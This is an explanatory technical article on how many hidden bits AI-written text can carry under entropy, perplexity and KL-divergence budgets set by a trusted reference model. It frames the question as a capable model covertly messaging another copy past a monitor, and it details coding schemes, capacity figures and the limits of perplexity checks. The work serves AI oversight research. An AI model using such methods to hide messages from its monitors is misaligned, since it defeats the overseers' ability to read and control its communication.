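# How much hidden information can AI text carry under entropy, perplexity and KL-divergence budgets set by a reference model?

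## What is being limited, and what kinds of budget are there?

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks innocent, so that an onlooker does not suspect it is there. Encryption makes a message unreadable but does not conceal its existence. Text suits steganography because almost any request has many acceptable answers, and the choice among them can carry information.

This is a practical worry for people who oversee AI systems. Suppose a developer has trained a model more capable than its supervisors, and still has an older, weaker model that it has more reason to trust. The developer can use the older model to score everything the new one writes, and hold back any text with a very low probability. But a text can be fairly likely under the older model and still carry a message that nobody on the developer's side can read, such as an instruction to another copy of the new model.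 A budget limits how far the new model's text may stray from the older model's probabilities, and the question is how many bits of hidden information the text can carry within that limit.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, report that current models show early signs of the ability. Models can reason in simple codes when someone instructs them to, though they get worse at it as the task gets more complex. How much a model could hide in principle is a separate matter, and an unsettled one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a fund for safety research named the Alignment Project, and one page of its research agenda, AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, lists as an open problem whether there are theoretical bounds on what a model can encode in natural language.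 The same page has a caution that applies to any such bound. Cryptographically strong steganography usually needs much deeper circuits than a language model has, so a network may never learn to use all the room that the mathematics allows it. (The fund has since closed to applications, after a first round of over £27 million, by AISI's account in *The Alignment Project*.)

### The prisoners' problem

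The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard setting in 1983. In Anderson's retelling in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape, but every letter between them passes through the warden, Willy. If Willy sees anything encrypted, he puts them in solitary confinement, so they have to hide their plan in letters that look harmless. Willy knows the method they use, and their safety depends entirely on a shared secret key that he doesn't have.

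With language models, Alice is the capable model. Bob, the receiver, is another copy of the model, a later step of the same model, or a person. Willy, the monitor, reads the text with the help of the older model, which is the reference model Q. The shared key is any random data that Alice and Bob have and Willy does not. Alice and Bob may not need to share a key beforehand. Anderson describes a scheme in which Alice encrypts her message under Bob's public key and hides the result in the parities of successive blocks of her letter, and Bob tries to decrypt every letter he gets.

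Simmons had the verification of nuclear treaties in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles without revealing their location. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an example in which such a report leaks one bit. The host country holds a decryption key and checks that each encrypted report decrypts to exactly the agreed message. Unknown to the host, every message has two valid encryptions, and the sender uses one to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. Every report passes the host's check, but the receiver learns one bit more than the host does.

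The extra bit was in the choice between two versions that were equally acceptable to the host, so reading the message more carefully would not have helped. Similarly, if four phrasings of a sentence would all pass, picking one of them can convey two bits.

Willy's model of ordinary letters determines which letters he would accept. Anderson thought the danger to the prisoners was that "his model might be better than theirs". When the writer is capable and the reference model is old, the prisoners probably have the advantage.

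One objection to the whole approach, from Anwar and colleagues, is that the classical theory needs a known distribution of innocent text. Nobody has one for the reasoning of language models, because collecting innocent samples requires already knowing which samples are innocent. A budget avoids this problem by simply defining a reference model, Q, as the standard. Anyone with Q's weights can run it, so its probabilities are available exactly. But Q does not describe what an honest, capable model would write. A harmless model that is merely better at chemistry will also differ from Q, and that difference counts against its budget.

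### Surprisal, entropy and divergence

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far, and a sampler draws one. The monitor sees text, not tokens, and in rare cases the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, found that at most 11 tokens in 1,000 differed from the standard split in ordinary sampled text, so a first analysis can treat a text and its token sequence as the same thing.

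The definitions are easiest to see on a toy reference model with only four tokens, A, B, C and D, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 at every step. (The example is a classroom standard; the University of Washington's *Class example* sets it as an exercise.)

The surprisal of a token is −log2 of its probability under Q, so A has 1 bit, B has 2, and C and D have 3 each. The surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. BDA has 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 bits, so its probability under Q is 2^−6, or 1/64.

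Entropy, H(Q), is the average surprisal of text that Q generates. For the toy model it is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per token. Real models can have much higher entropy at a single step. In Jiang's example, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, has 5.62 bits of entropy for the next token after the words "I'll call you this", as much as a choice among about 49 equally likely tokens.

If the text is instead generated with probabilities P but still scored with Q, its average surprisal is the cross-entropy, E_P[−log2 Q]. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token. The three tokens of BDA average 2 bits each, so their perplexity is 2² = 4.

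The KL divergence measures how far P is from Q:

D(P‖Q) = E_P[log2(P/Q)]

The KL divergence can be read as the average evidence, in bits, that a token gives for "P wrote this" over "Q wrote this" when P did write it. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) sets out the properties that matter for text. The divergence is never negative, and it is infinite if P can write something to which Q gives probability zero. It also obeys a chain rule, by which the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given what came before. Per-token budgets therefore add up to a budget for the whole text.

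Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence fit together in one identity. Since −log2 Q = −log2 P + log2(P/Q), averaging both sides over text from P gives

E_P[−log2 Q] = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The surprise the monitor measures is the writer's own randomness plus the writer's distance from Q. Here is that sum for four writers, all scored by the toy reference model.

| Writer's probabilities P | H(P) | D(P‖Q) | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
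|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Q | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 3.36 |
| All four tokens equally likely | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.76 |
| A with 3/8, D with 5/8 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 2.25 | 4.76 |
| Always A | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The two middle writers have the same perplexity because perplexity depends only on the sum of entropy and divergence. One has 2 bits of randomness per token, which can carry a message, and stays close to Q. The other has less than half as much randomness, and its divergence from Q is five times as large. The writer who always writes A has lower perplexity than Q's own text, although anyone who looked at a page of it would see that Q had not written it. Divergence also changes when P and Q swap places. For the writer who always writes A, D(P‖Q) is 1 bit, while D(Q‖P) is infinite because Q often writes tokens that this writer never would.

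The last quantity is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one variable by knowing another. For a message M and a text T, it is I(M;T) = H(T) − H(T|M), the entropy of the text minus the entropy that remains once you know the message. If the receiver holds a key K, the relevant version is I(M;T|K), where both entropies are also conditioned on K.

A small scheme on the toy model shows what the key does. For each token, the capable model and the receiver share one secret random bit. The capable model takes a message bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and flips it if the key bit is 1. It writes A if the result is 0, and B, C or D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if the result is 1. The receiver recovers the message bit by checking whether the token is A and undoing the flip. Each token has 1.75 bits of entropy given the key, and 0.75 on average given the message too, so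 I(M;T|K) is exactly 1 bit. Without the key, each token is equally likely whichever message bit is sent, so I(M;T) is 0 and the bit is hidden from the monitor. The token probabilities also match Q's, with A appearing half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each.

### Three budgets, by what the monitor has to see

A monitor can enforce a perplexity cap on a single text. It runs the reference model over the text, averages the surprisals and rejects the text if the average is too high. With a cap of 4 on the toy model, BDA just passes and BDD, at a perplexity of about 6.3, fails. This is by far the easiest check to run, because the monitor doesn't need to know anything about the model that wrote the text.

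*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) proposes a check of roughly this kind, based on a ratio of perplexities. In a preliminary experiment with a colour-based hiding scheme, a paired test over 300 samples found a clear difference in the score (t = 5.11). The average shift was small, however, at about 0.3 standard deviations of the paired differences, and a monitor in practice has no clean version of the same text for comparison.

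An output-distribution budget limits D(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of texts as the monitor sees them, averaged over all the messages the capable model might hide and all the keys it might use. A single text has no divergence, so the monitor needs many texts. The writer who uses all four tokens equally often gives the monitor 0.25 bits of evidence per token on average. After 40 tokens that comes to 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, provided the monitor already knew which P to test for. A real monitor would have to estimate P from samples. At 5 bits per token there are roughly 2^500 typical texts of 100 tokens, so it would never see the same one twice. In practice it can only test for particular oddities.

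The classical theory nevertheless uses this budget. Christian Cachin's definition of secure steganography requires a small divergence of this kind, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) expresses the capacity of a hidden channel in terms of the text's entropy and its divergence from innocent text. The one-bit scheme above has zero divergence by this measure, so a monitor could collect its output for years without detecting it.

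A sampling-distribution budget limits the probabilities from which the sampler draws each token, given all the information available to the capable model, including the message and the key. To apply this budget, the monitor needs access to the model's probabilities. In the one-bit scheme, the model has already computed whether the token should be A before it samples. Its probabilities are then either 1 for A and 0 for the rest, or 0 for A and 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 for the others. Both distributions have a KL divergence of exactly 1 bit from Q. The same text therefore uses none of an output-distribution budget but 1 bit per token of a sampling-distribution budget, which equals the amount of information it hides.

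The schemes Jiang studies for real language models have the same two layers. A fixed key rules out some tokens that the model could normally generate, but averaged over keys, every token keeps its ordinary probability.

A budget on the sampling distribution limits hidden information only if the randomness comes from outside the model. A capable model that could pick its own "random" numbers might report exactly Q's probabilities at every step, then pick a number that selects A whenever the hidden message requires it. The reported divergence would be zero, but the text would still carry the hidden bit.

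Budgets on a model's own probabilities are already used for other purposes. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, say that all current leading language models are trained with a penalty on KL divergence from a base model, though they doubt that the penalty would restrain a more advanced system. The post *To limit impact, limit KL-divergence* proposes, as a general safety measure, capping KL divergence from a model known to be harmless. The most developed example is copyright protection. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) examines systems that limit the divergence between the model a company serves and an "anchor" model that was not trained on the protected work.

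The copyright analysis also shows a weakness of KL divergence. Because it is an average, a served model can stay within budget while sometimes departing far from the anchor. In that study, a passage of 50 protected tokens had a median surprisal of about 231 bits under the anchor, so the anchor would essentially never produce it by chance. Yet a KL budget of about 115 bits, half that surprisal, lets the served model reproduce the passage half the time if it behaves exactly like the anchor otherwise. Max-divergence is stricter because it takes the largest value of log2(P/Q) over all texts instead of the average. With a max-divergence of 115 bits, the served model could produce the same passage with a probability of at most about 2^−115.

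## How much can text hide while matching the reference model exactly?

The strictest budget a monitor can set on the output distribution is zero divergence from the reference model. The capable model's texts, averaged over all hidden messages and keys, must then have exactly the reference model's probabilities. The one-bit scheme on the toy model meets this budget while hiding one bit in every token. The reference model's entropy limits how much text can hide here, and the best recent coding methods get within about 2% of that limit.

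### Cachin's definition

In 1998 Christian Cachin treated Willy's task as a statistical test between two distributions. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, state his definition as follows. Let P_C be the distribution of cover text, which is ordinary text with nothing hidden in it, and P_S the distribution of text that carries messages. The scheme is perfectly secure if

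D(P_C‖P_S) = 0

A looser standard, ε-security, allows a divergence of up to a small number ε. Cachin used this bound to derive limits on how reliably any monitor can detect the scheme.

With a reference model as the standard, P_C is Q and P_S is P, so Cachin measures D(Q‖P), from cover text to altered text, while the output-distribution budget limits D(P‖Q). Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write the divergence in the opposite order to Cachin in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*. The order makes no difference when the divergence is zero, but otherwise the two values can differ greatly.

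Cachin also offered a version for long texts, in which the divergence per token only has to shrink towards zero as the text grows. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, reasonably object that calling this "perfect security" is misleading. Suppose the total divergence grows with the square root of the length, from 100 bits after 10,000 tokens to 1,000 bits after a million. The divergence per token falls from 0.01 to 0.001 bits, but the monitor's chance of making a mistake also shrinks towards zero as the text grows. A zero budget therefore has to apply to the total divergence over the whole text.

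### The entropy bound

Let M be the hidden message, K the shared key and T the text. The number of hidden bits is I(M;T|K), which measures how much a receiver with the key learns about the message from the text. Then

I(M;T|K) = H(T|K) − H(T|M,K) ≤ H(T|K) ≤ H(T) = H(Q)

The left-hand equality is the definition of mutual information. H(T|M,K) is the entropy left in the text once you know both the message and the key. Entropy is never negative here, so dropping that term can't make the total smaller. Knowing the key can't raise the average uncertainty about the text, so H(T|K) is at most H(T). Under a zero budget, the text has Q's distribution, so its entropy equals Q's.

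No scheme can exceed this limit, however capable the model. On the toy model the limit is 1.75 bits per token, or 1,750 bits for 1,000 tokens. The one-bit scheme falls short by 0.75 bits per token because, when the coded bit is 1, the writer picks among B, C and D at random, and those picks carry no message. A scheme reaches the limit only if the message and the key together determine every token and the key alone reveals nothing about the text.

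The ceiling is an average, so a single text can carry more. DDD has a surprisal of 9 bits, compared with an average of 5.25 bits for three-token texts, and a good scheme can hide 9 bits in it. But DDD appears only once in 512 texts on average, and the scheme can't use it more often without changing the probabilities.

One technical condition is that Q's entropy must be finite. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives an example of a model that violates this condition. The model writes only the letter "a" and produces exactly t of them with probability 1/log2(t+1) − 1/log2(t+2). These probabilities add up to 1, but the entropy is infinite. Deployed models have a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length, so their entropy is always finite.

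### Why the bound can be reached

Hiding data in text is compression run in reverse. A compressor turns text into bits and gives more likely texts shorter bit strings. An ideal compressor uses exactly as many bits as the text's surprisal, and its output looks like random bits, because any pattern left in it would allow further compression. Feeding random bits into the decompressor produces text with exactly the probabilities that the compressor assumes.

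The toy model's probabilities are all powers of ½, so it has a perfect code: A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. If the decompressor reads random coin flips, it writes A whenever the next flip is 0, which is half the time. It writes B a quarter of the time and C and D an eighth of the time each, which matches Q's probabilities. If the sender replaces the coin flips with the hidden bits 101110, the decompressor writes BDA, and the receiver recovers the bits by compressing BDA again. The three tokens carry six bits, which is exactly the surprisal of BDA. Over many texts, the average is 1.75 bits per token.

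Real messages don't look like coin flips, so the sender scrambles the message with the shared key, as in the one-bit scheme. The result looks random to anyone without the key. Even if the monitor knows the whole method and runs the compressor on every text, it will get equally patternless bits from texts with and without hidden messages.

A real language model's probabilities aren't powers of ½, so a code that handled one token at a time would waste part of a bit at nearly every step. A textbook compressor that codes the whole text at once wastes only about two bits in total, which is negligible unless the text is very short.

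Before language models, Q was hard to work with. Wang and Moulin remark that cover texts have such complicated distributions that building a large code by sampling them would be highly impractical. They describe a method of Cachin's that doesn't require knowing any probabilities. Alice and Bob agree on a hash function, which turns any letter into a short number, and Alice searches through innocent letters until she finds one whose number is her message. If every number is equally likely, her letters have exactly the right distribution. But hiding 10 bits takes about 1,000 tries on average, and hiding 20 bits takes about a million. A language model makes this search unnecessary because it explicitly computes the probability of every next token.

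### How close practical methods come

Yan and Murawaki tested their method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by having it continue the first ten words of web passages. It sampled from its full vocabulary at its ordinary probabilities. With random 128-bit messages, the texts carried 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98% of the entropy. Earlier zero-divergence methods carried 39% to 97% in the same test. For messages of 32 to 8,192 bits, the new method's share stayed between 99.2% and 100.4%. Figures slightly above 100% don't violate the bound, because a batch of sampled texts can by chance have slightly more surprisal than average.

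Chat models are a harder case because most of their tokens are highly predictable. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, tested their method on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models answered ordinary user instructions in up to 800 tokens, again with full vocabularies and unmodified probabilities. The method used 98.4% of the available information with Mistral v0.3, 99.1% with Qwen2 and 99.2% with Llama 3, while seven earlier methods used between 40% and 93%.

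Pang and Bai also derive a guaranteed minimum rate for long messages, H − √(λ/2^N)/ln 2 bits per token. H is the average entropy per token, 2^N is the largest number of candidate messages the method tracks (N was 20 in the tests), and λ sets how rarely the guarantee may fail. With λ = 20 and N = 20, the minimum would be about 0.006 bits per token below H. But the proof seems to have a gap. It bounds a sum of squared errors, each multiplied by the square of a token's probability, and then applies the same bound to the sum without those multipliers. Since the multipliers are below 1, the second sum can be larger, so the formula may be too optimistic for texts with many rare tokens. The measured rates don't depend on this formula.

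### What the sender and receiver need

Rates this high depend on the receiver repeating the sender's calculation exactly. Both need Q's probabilities at every step, which means the same weights, sampling settings and prompt. Pang and Bai exclude any case where the two sides have different access to the model. Yan and Murawaki had to calculate with extra decimal places because rounding could make the receiver extract the wrong message. A human receiver would need a copy of Q and software to run it. A later step of the same model already has the prompt and the text in its context, but it would have to do the decoding inside its own network, where AISI's caution about circuit depth applies.

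To reach exactly zero divergence whatever the message, the two sides need a key as long as the message, and they can use it only once. Practical methods stretch a short key into a long stream of pseudorandom bits. The divergence is then no longer strictly zero, but a monitor with realistic computing power can't detect the difference unless it can break the pseudorandom generator. Both coding methods have this kind of security, which cryptographers call computational security.

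With a zero budget, the developer would also lose everything it gained by training a new model, because answers with exactly Q's distribution are on average no better than the old model's. The texts could still carry hidden information up to the full entropy of Q.

### When the text may change on the way

So far we have assumed that the receiver gets the text exactly as the sender wrote it. But a monitor could rewrite every answer before passing it on, for instance by having another model paraphrase it. Wang and Moulin call such a monitor an active warden. In their model, the sender gets an innocent cover text of N independent symbols and may change it up to a set limit. The warden may then change the result up to a limit of its own, and the receiver doesn't know what rule the warden used.

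They prove that perfectly secure schemes can have a positive capacity, meaning that the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to the length of the text. Earlier perfectly secure codes hid far fewer bits. One family they cite had a rate of about (log N)/N for a text of N symbols, or about 10 bits in a text of 1,000 symbols. They also find that matching the cover's full distribution does not reduce capacity more than matching only how often each symbol appears.

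In the toy model, paraphrasing reduces the hidden capacity but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the monitor's paraphraser has a 10% chance of flipping whether each token is an A. In the one-bit scheme, the receiver then misreads 10% of the bits. The standard formula for such a channel gives a capacity of 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits per token, which the sender can approach by adding redundancy to the message before applying the key. The sender's text still has exactly Q's probabilities, because the key makes the coded bits random however redundant they are. To reduce the capacity to zero, the paraphraser would have to flip the A-or-not choice half the time, making it independent of the original text.

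It is less clear how far this applies to real text, because Wang and Moulin assume independent symbols, which they describe as a simplification, and the words in a sentence depend on one another. A paraphraser that preserves the meaning of a text also preserves any information the sender hid in that meaning.

### Different tokens, same text

The receiver usually gets a string of characters and has to split it into tokens again. Feng and colleagues give the example of "mistrust", which a model might write as one token or as "mis" followed by "trust", producing the same text either way. If the receiver splits the string differently from the sender, it will calculate different probabilities from that point on and lose the rest of the message.

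A choice that the receiver can't see carries no information, so the true ceiling is the entropy of the string, S. The tokens determine the string, which gives

H(S) = H(T) − H(T|S)

where H(T|S) is the uncertainty about the tokens that remains after reading the string. Say Q gives the single token "mistrust" a probability of 0.03 and the pair "mis" and "trust" a probability of 0.01. The string then has a probability of 0.04 and a surprisal of 4.64 bits. The average surprisal of the tokens behind it is 5.46 bits. The missing 0.81 bits went into a choice between two spellings of the same word.

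For ordinary sampled text, the correction is small. Jiang found that at most 11 tokens in 1,000 differ from the standard split, which suggests a correction of about 0.1 bits per token. It is probably smaller, because most strings leave little doubt about where the unusual splits could be. Practical methods have lost much more than that. Feng and colleagues report that their method, which comes close to the theoretical limit, raised the embedding rate over an earlier secure method by more than 160% in English with Llama 3 and by 25% in Chinese with Qwen 2.5. The gains were largest when the models could choose from many candidate tokens.

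### How much entropy language models have

The ceiling therefore depends on how much entropy the reference model has, and this varies a great deal with its training and settings.

Temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. On the toy model, a temperature of 2 raises the entropy from 1.75 to 1.94 bits, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 1.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero. Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens. The common "top-p" rule keeps the likeliest tokens until their total probability reaches p. At p = 0.75, the toy model keeps only A and B, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy falls to 0.92 bits.

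These settings have to count as part of the reference model. If the monitor's standard is Q at temperature 0.6, text sampled at temperature 1 does not match it exactly. At temperature zero, Q permits only one text for each prompt, so in that case a zero budget leaves no room to hide anything in the text.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how training changes the entropy in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They use the branching factor, which is roughly the average number of equally likely options for the next token. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits per token. The measure ignores meaning, so two near-synonyms with equal probability count as two branches. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a drawback for research on diversity, but it is right for hidden messages, because the choice between two synonyms can carry a bit.

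Chat models have far less entropy than the base models they come from, which are trained only to predict text. The training that turns a base model into a chat model typically divides the branching factor by 2 to 5, which removes 1 to 2.3 bits of entropy per token. At the start of an answer, the branching factor can fall from 12 to 1.2, which cuts the entropy from 3.6 bits per token to 0.26.

Yang and colleagues traced the change through a public series of training checkpoints on a story-writing task. Fine-tuning on example answers cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training on human preferences lowered it to 2.17 with either PPO, a reinforcement learning method, or DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh outputs preserved some of the breadth. Either stage can have the larger effect. In the OLMo-2 models, fine-tuning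 on example answers reduced the branching factor more at 7 billion parameters (42%, against 21% for DPO), while DPO reduced it more at 13 billion (26%, against 15% for fine-tuning).

The evidence on reinforcement learning in reasoning models is indirect. Yang and colleagues tested Llama models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The imitating models had lower branching factors than chat models that answered directly, at every answer length compared.

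The table converts the measurements into bits per token and bits per 1,000-token answer. MMLU-STEM is a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, which the models answered with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and task | Sampling | Bits per token | Bits per 1,000 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | T = 1, full vocabulary | 5.93 | 5,930 | Yan and Murawaki |
| Base model, stories | T = 1, p = 0.9 | 2.02 | 2,020 | Yang and colleagues |
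| After example answers, stories | T = 1, p = 0.9 | 1.23 | 1,230 | Yang and colleagues |
| After DPO or PPO, stories | T = 1, p = 0.9 | 1.12 | 1,120 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen2 chat, user instructions | T = 1, full vocabulary | 1.56 | 1,560 | Pang and Bai |
| Mistral v0.3 chat, user instructions | T = 1, full vocabulary | 0.82 | 820 | Pang and Bai |
| Llama 3 chat, user instructions | T = 1, full vocabulary | 0.62 | 620 | Pang and Bai |
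| Llama-3-70B base, MMLU-STEM | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | 0.39 | 390 | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B chat, MMLU-STEM | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | 0.36 | 360 | Yang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, MMLU-STEM | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | 0.30 | 300 | Yang and colleagues |

In these tests, a chat model's 1,000-token answer could hide roughly 300 to 1,600 bits, or about 40 to 200 bytes. Different model families split text into tokens differently, so comparisons between families mean little. Yang and colleagues describe their absolute values as lower bounds, because a limited sample misses rare, high-entropy passages. Pang and Bai's entropy formula appears to be misprinted, and their perplexities suggest somewhat higher entropy than the table shows, between 0.9 and 1.8 bits per token. But they recovered 0.67 to 1.60 message bits per token, which fits the table's lower figures.

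None of these models is near the frontier of 2026. This matters less here because the ceiling depends on the entropy of the older reference model, whatever model wrote the text. A smaller model also tends to predict text less well, so its entropy may be higher.

A developer can reduce how much information text can hide by choosing a reference with a low temperature, and on some tasks this doesn't lower accuracy. On MMLU-STEM, the Llama-3-70B chat model answered 78.5% of questions correctly at T = 0.6 and p = 0.9, and 75.9% at T = 1 with its full vocabulary. The base model's accuracy differed much more between these settings, at 78.0% and 63.5%. A low temperature is less suitable for stories, because people want some variety in them.

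### Where the entropy is

The figure of 0.6 bits per token is an average, and individual tokens can have much more or much less. Yan and Murawaki show a step where "coli" is almost certain to be the next token, which leaves practically no room to hide anything. If Q gives one token 99% and a single alternative 1%, the step has 0.08 bits of entropy. Jiang's example had 5.62 bits at one step. If one token in ten had that much entropy and the rest had 0.08 bits, the average would be about 0.63 bits, close to the figure for Llama 3, and a tenth of the tokens would carry most of the message.

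Entropy also tends to fall as an answer goes on. Yang and colleagues find this in both base and chat models, even when the prompt is a random string. To find out why, they replaced the model's own earlier text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model went on writing. Models carrying out a plan also had more options for the next step when they received news that upset the plan than when everything went as expected, although the effect was weaker in heavily trained chat models. An AI agent that keeps getting unexpected results may therefore have more room to hide information than the table suggests.

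Reasoning models have the lowest entropy per token in the table, but they write much more, which increases the total that each response can carry. At 0.30 bits per token, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning could carry 3,000 bits, more than twice as much as a 1,000-token story from the preference-trained model.

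## How much can text hide under a cap on perplexity?

The capable model can choose texts with any probabilities, as long as each text's perplexity stays within the cap. The cap still puts a hard limit on the number of hidden bits, because the reference model can assign high probability to only a limited number of texts.

### Counting the texts that pass

If the monitor rejects every text with more than L bits of surprisal, each text that passes has a probability of at least 2^−L under Q. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so at most 2^L texts can pass. With a limit of 3 bits, for example, each passing text has a probability of at least 1/8, so at most eight texts can pass.

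A receiver who gets one of 2^L possible texts can learn at most L bits from it:

I(M;T|K) ≤ H(T|K) ≤ L

No code can exceed this limit, even with a shared key, because a key changes which message each text stands for but not which texts pass the monitor. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, use the same count in a proof about data compression. Applying it to hidden messages requires only the definition of mutual information.

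If the perplexity cap is p, a text of n tokens has at most n·log2 p bits of surprisal, so it can hide at most that many bits. With a cap of 4, a 1,000-token text can hide at most 2,000 bits (250 bytes), enough for about 250 characters of uncompressed plain text. Doubling the cap raises the limit by one bit per token.

This limit assumes a fixed length, but letting the writer choose any length up to 1,000 tokens raises it by less than half a bit, because at most 4 + 4² + … + 4^1000 texts can pass.

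The limit of L bits applies only to what the text conveys beyond its prompt, because Q's probabilities depend on the prompt. A text that copies a password from the prompt may have very little surprisal, yet a receiver who hasn't seen the prompt learns the password from it.

### The most a writer can hide

A monitor that sees many texts could limit their average surprisal instead. The identity for cross-entropy then gives the same kind of bound:

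I(M;T|K) ≤ H(P) = E_P[−log2 Q] − D(P‖Q) ≤ E_P[−log2 Q]

An average surprisal of 2 bits per token therefore allows at most 2 hidden bits per token. The middle expression also shows that the writer falls short of this limit by at least its divergence from Q. The writer can reach the limit only if that divergence is zero, which makes its average surprisal equal to Q's entropy. At any higher or lower average, part of the surprisal carries no hidden message.

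To waste as little as possible, the writer needs the distribution with the highest entropy for a given average surprisal. Polyanskiy and Wu treat the general problem of maximising entropy when each outcome has a cost and the average cost has a limit. The best probabilities are proportional to exp(−λ·cost) for some number λ. If the cost is surprisal, this becomes

Q_β = Q^β / Z(β), where Z(β) is the sum of Q^β over all outcomes

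A short calculation confirms it. For any P with average surprisal c,

D(P‖Q_β) = βc + log2 Z(β) − H(P)

A divergence is never negative, so H(P) can't exceed βc + log2 Z(β), and it reaches that value only when P is Q_β. The writer therefore needs to choose β so that Q_β has the allowed average surprisal, c.

For a single token, Q_β is the reference model at temperature 1/β. For β = 2 on the toy model, squaring the probabilities gives 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/64, which add up to 22/64, so the new probabilities are 16/22, 4/22, 1/22 and 1/22. The new distribution has an average surprisal under Q of 30/22, or 1.364 bits, and an entropy of 1.187 bits. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

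| β | Temperature | Average surprisal | Perplexity | Most hidden bits per token | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.364 | 2.57 | 1.187 | 0.177 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.750 | 3.36 | 1.750 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.000 | 4.00 | 1.937 | 0.063 |
| 0 | infinite | 2.250 | 4.76 | 2.000 | 0.250 |

At a perplexity of 4, 1,000 tokens of toy text can hide 1,937 bits on average, compared with the 2,000 that the count allows. Keeping every text under the cap, rather than only the average, reduces this by about four bits. A cap above 4.76 has no effect on the maximum, because a writer choosing among four tokens hides the most by making them all equally likely.

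In *OD-Stega*, Huang, Just and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same family of distributions from a different constraint, a limit on the KL divergence at each token. They show that a sender hides the most bits under that limit by raising the temperature. A sender can therefore fill a perplexity cap by raising or lowering the temperature and then using the coding methods that work at zero divergence.

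### Whole texts and single tokens

The toy model's tokens are independent, so changing the temperature of each token is the same as raising the probability of the whole text to a power. In a real language model, each token depends on the ones before it, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two operations then differ. Temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every step, and according to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the two operations agree only if the product of these rescaling factors is the same for every text, which is rare. Raising the whole text's probability to a power gives the exact maximum that text can hide at a given average surprisal.

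*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes two tokens, each a or b. The first is a with probability 0.6. After an a, the second is another a with probability 0.9, and after a b both tokens are equally likely. Squaring the whole-text probabilities gives texts that start with b a total probability of 0.213, while a temperature of ½ gives them 0.308. With temperature, the choice of first token depends only on the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, not on how uncertain the text becomes after a b.

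For hidden messages, the difference is small in this case. The temperature version has an average surprisal of 1.357 bits per text and an entropy of 1.264 bits. The best distribution with the same average surprisal has an entropy of 1.272 bits, so the writer loses less than 1% of the possible entropy by using the easier method. The gap could be larger in long texts, but the whole-text version is also much harder to produce, because the writer has to weigh all possible continuations before choosing each token.

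### False alarms

Lowering the cap leaves less room for hidden information, but a cap that is too low also rejects the reference model's own text. In the toy model, the share of these texts rejected rises from almost none to almost all over a narrow range of caps. A text of 1,000 tokens from Q has 1,750 bits of surprisal on average, with a standard deviation of about 26. A cap of 1.80 bits per token (perplexity 3.48) rejects about 3% of these texts, a cap of 1.75 (perplexity 3.36) rejects about half, and a cap of 1.70 (perplexity 3.25) rejects about 97%. This range gets narrower as texts get longer.

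A monitor that judges each text separately can't do much better by checking something other than perplexity. A theorem in Polyanskiy and Wu's book limits how much of a source's output any list of 2^k texts can cover. For any τ above zero, the share covered is at most the probability that a text's surprisal is k + τ bits or less, plus 2^−τ. With k = 1,650 and τ = 10, the list covers less than 0.2% of the toy model's 1,000-token texts. So any rule that reduces the room to 1,650 bits, whether it is based on grammar, style or anything else, has to reject more than 99.8% of what Q would write. A monitor that accepts most of Q's text can't reduce the room far below 1,750 bits, which is Q's entropy and also the ceiling under a zero divergence budget.

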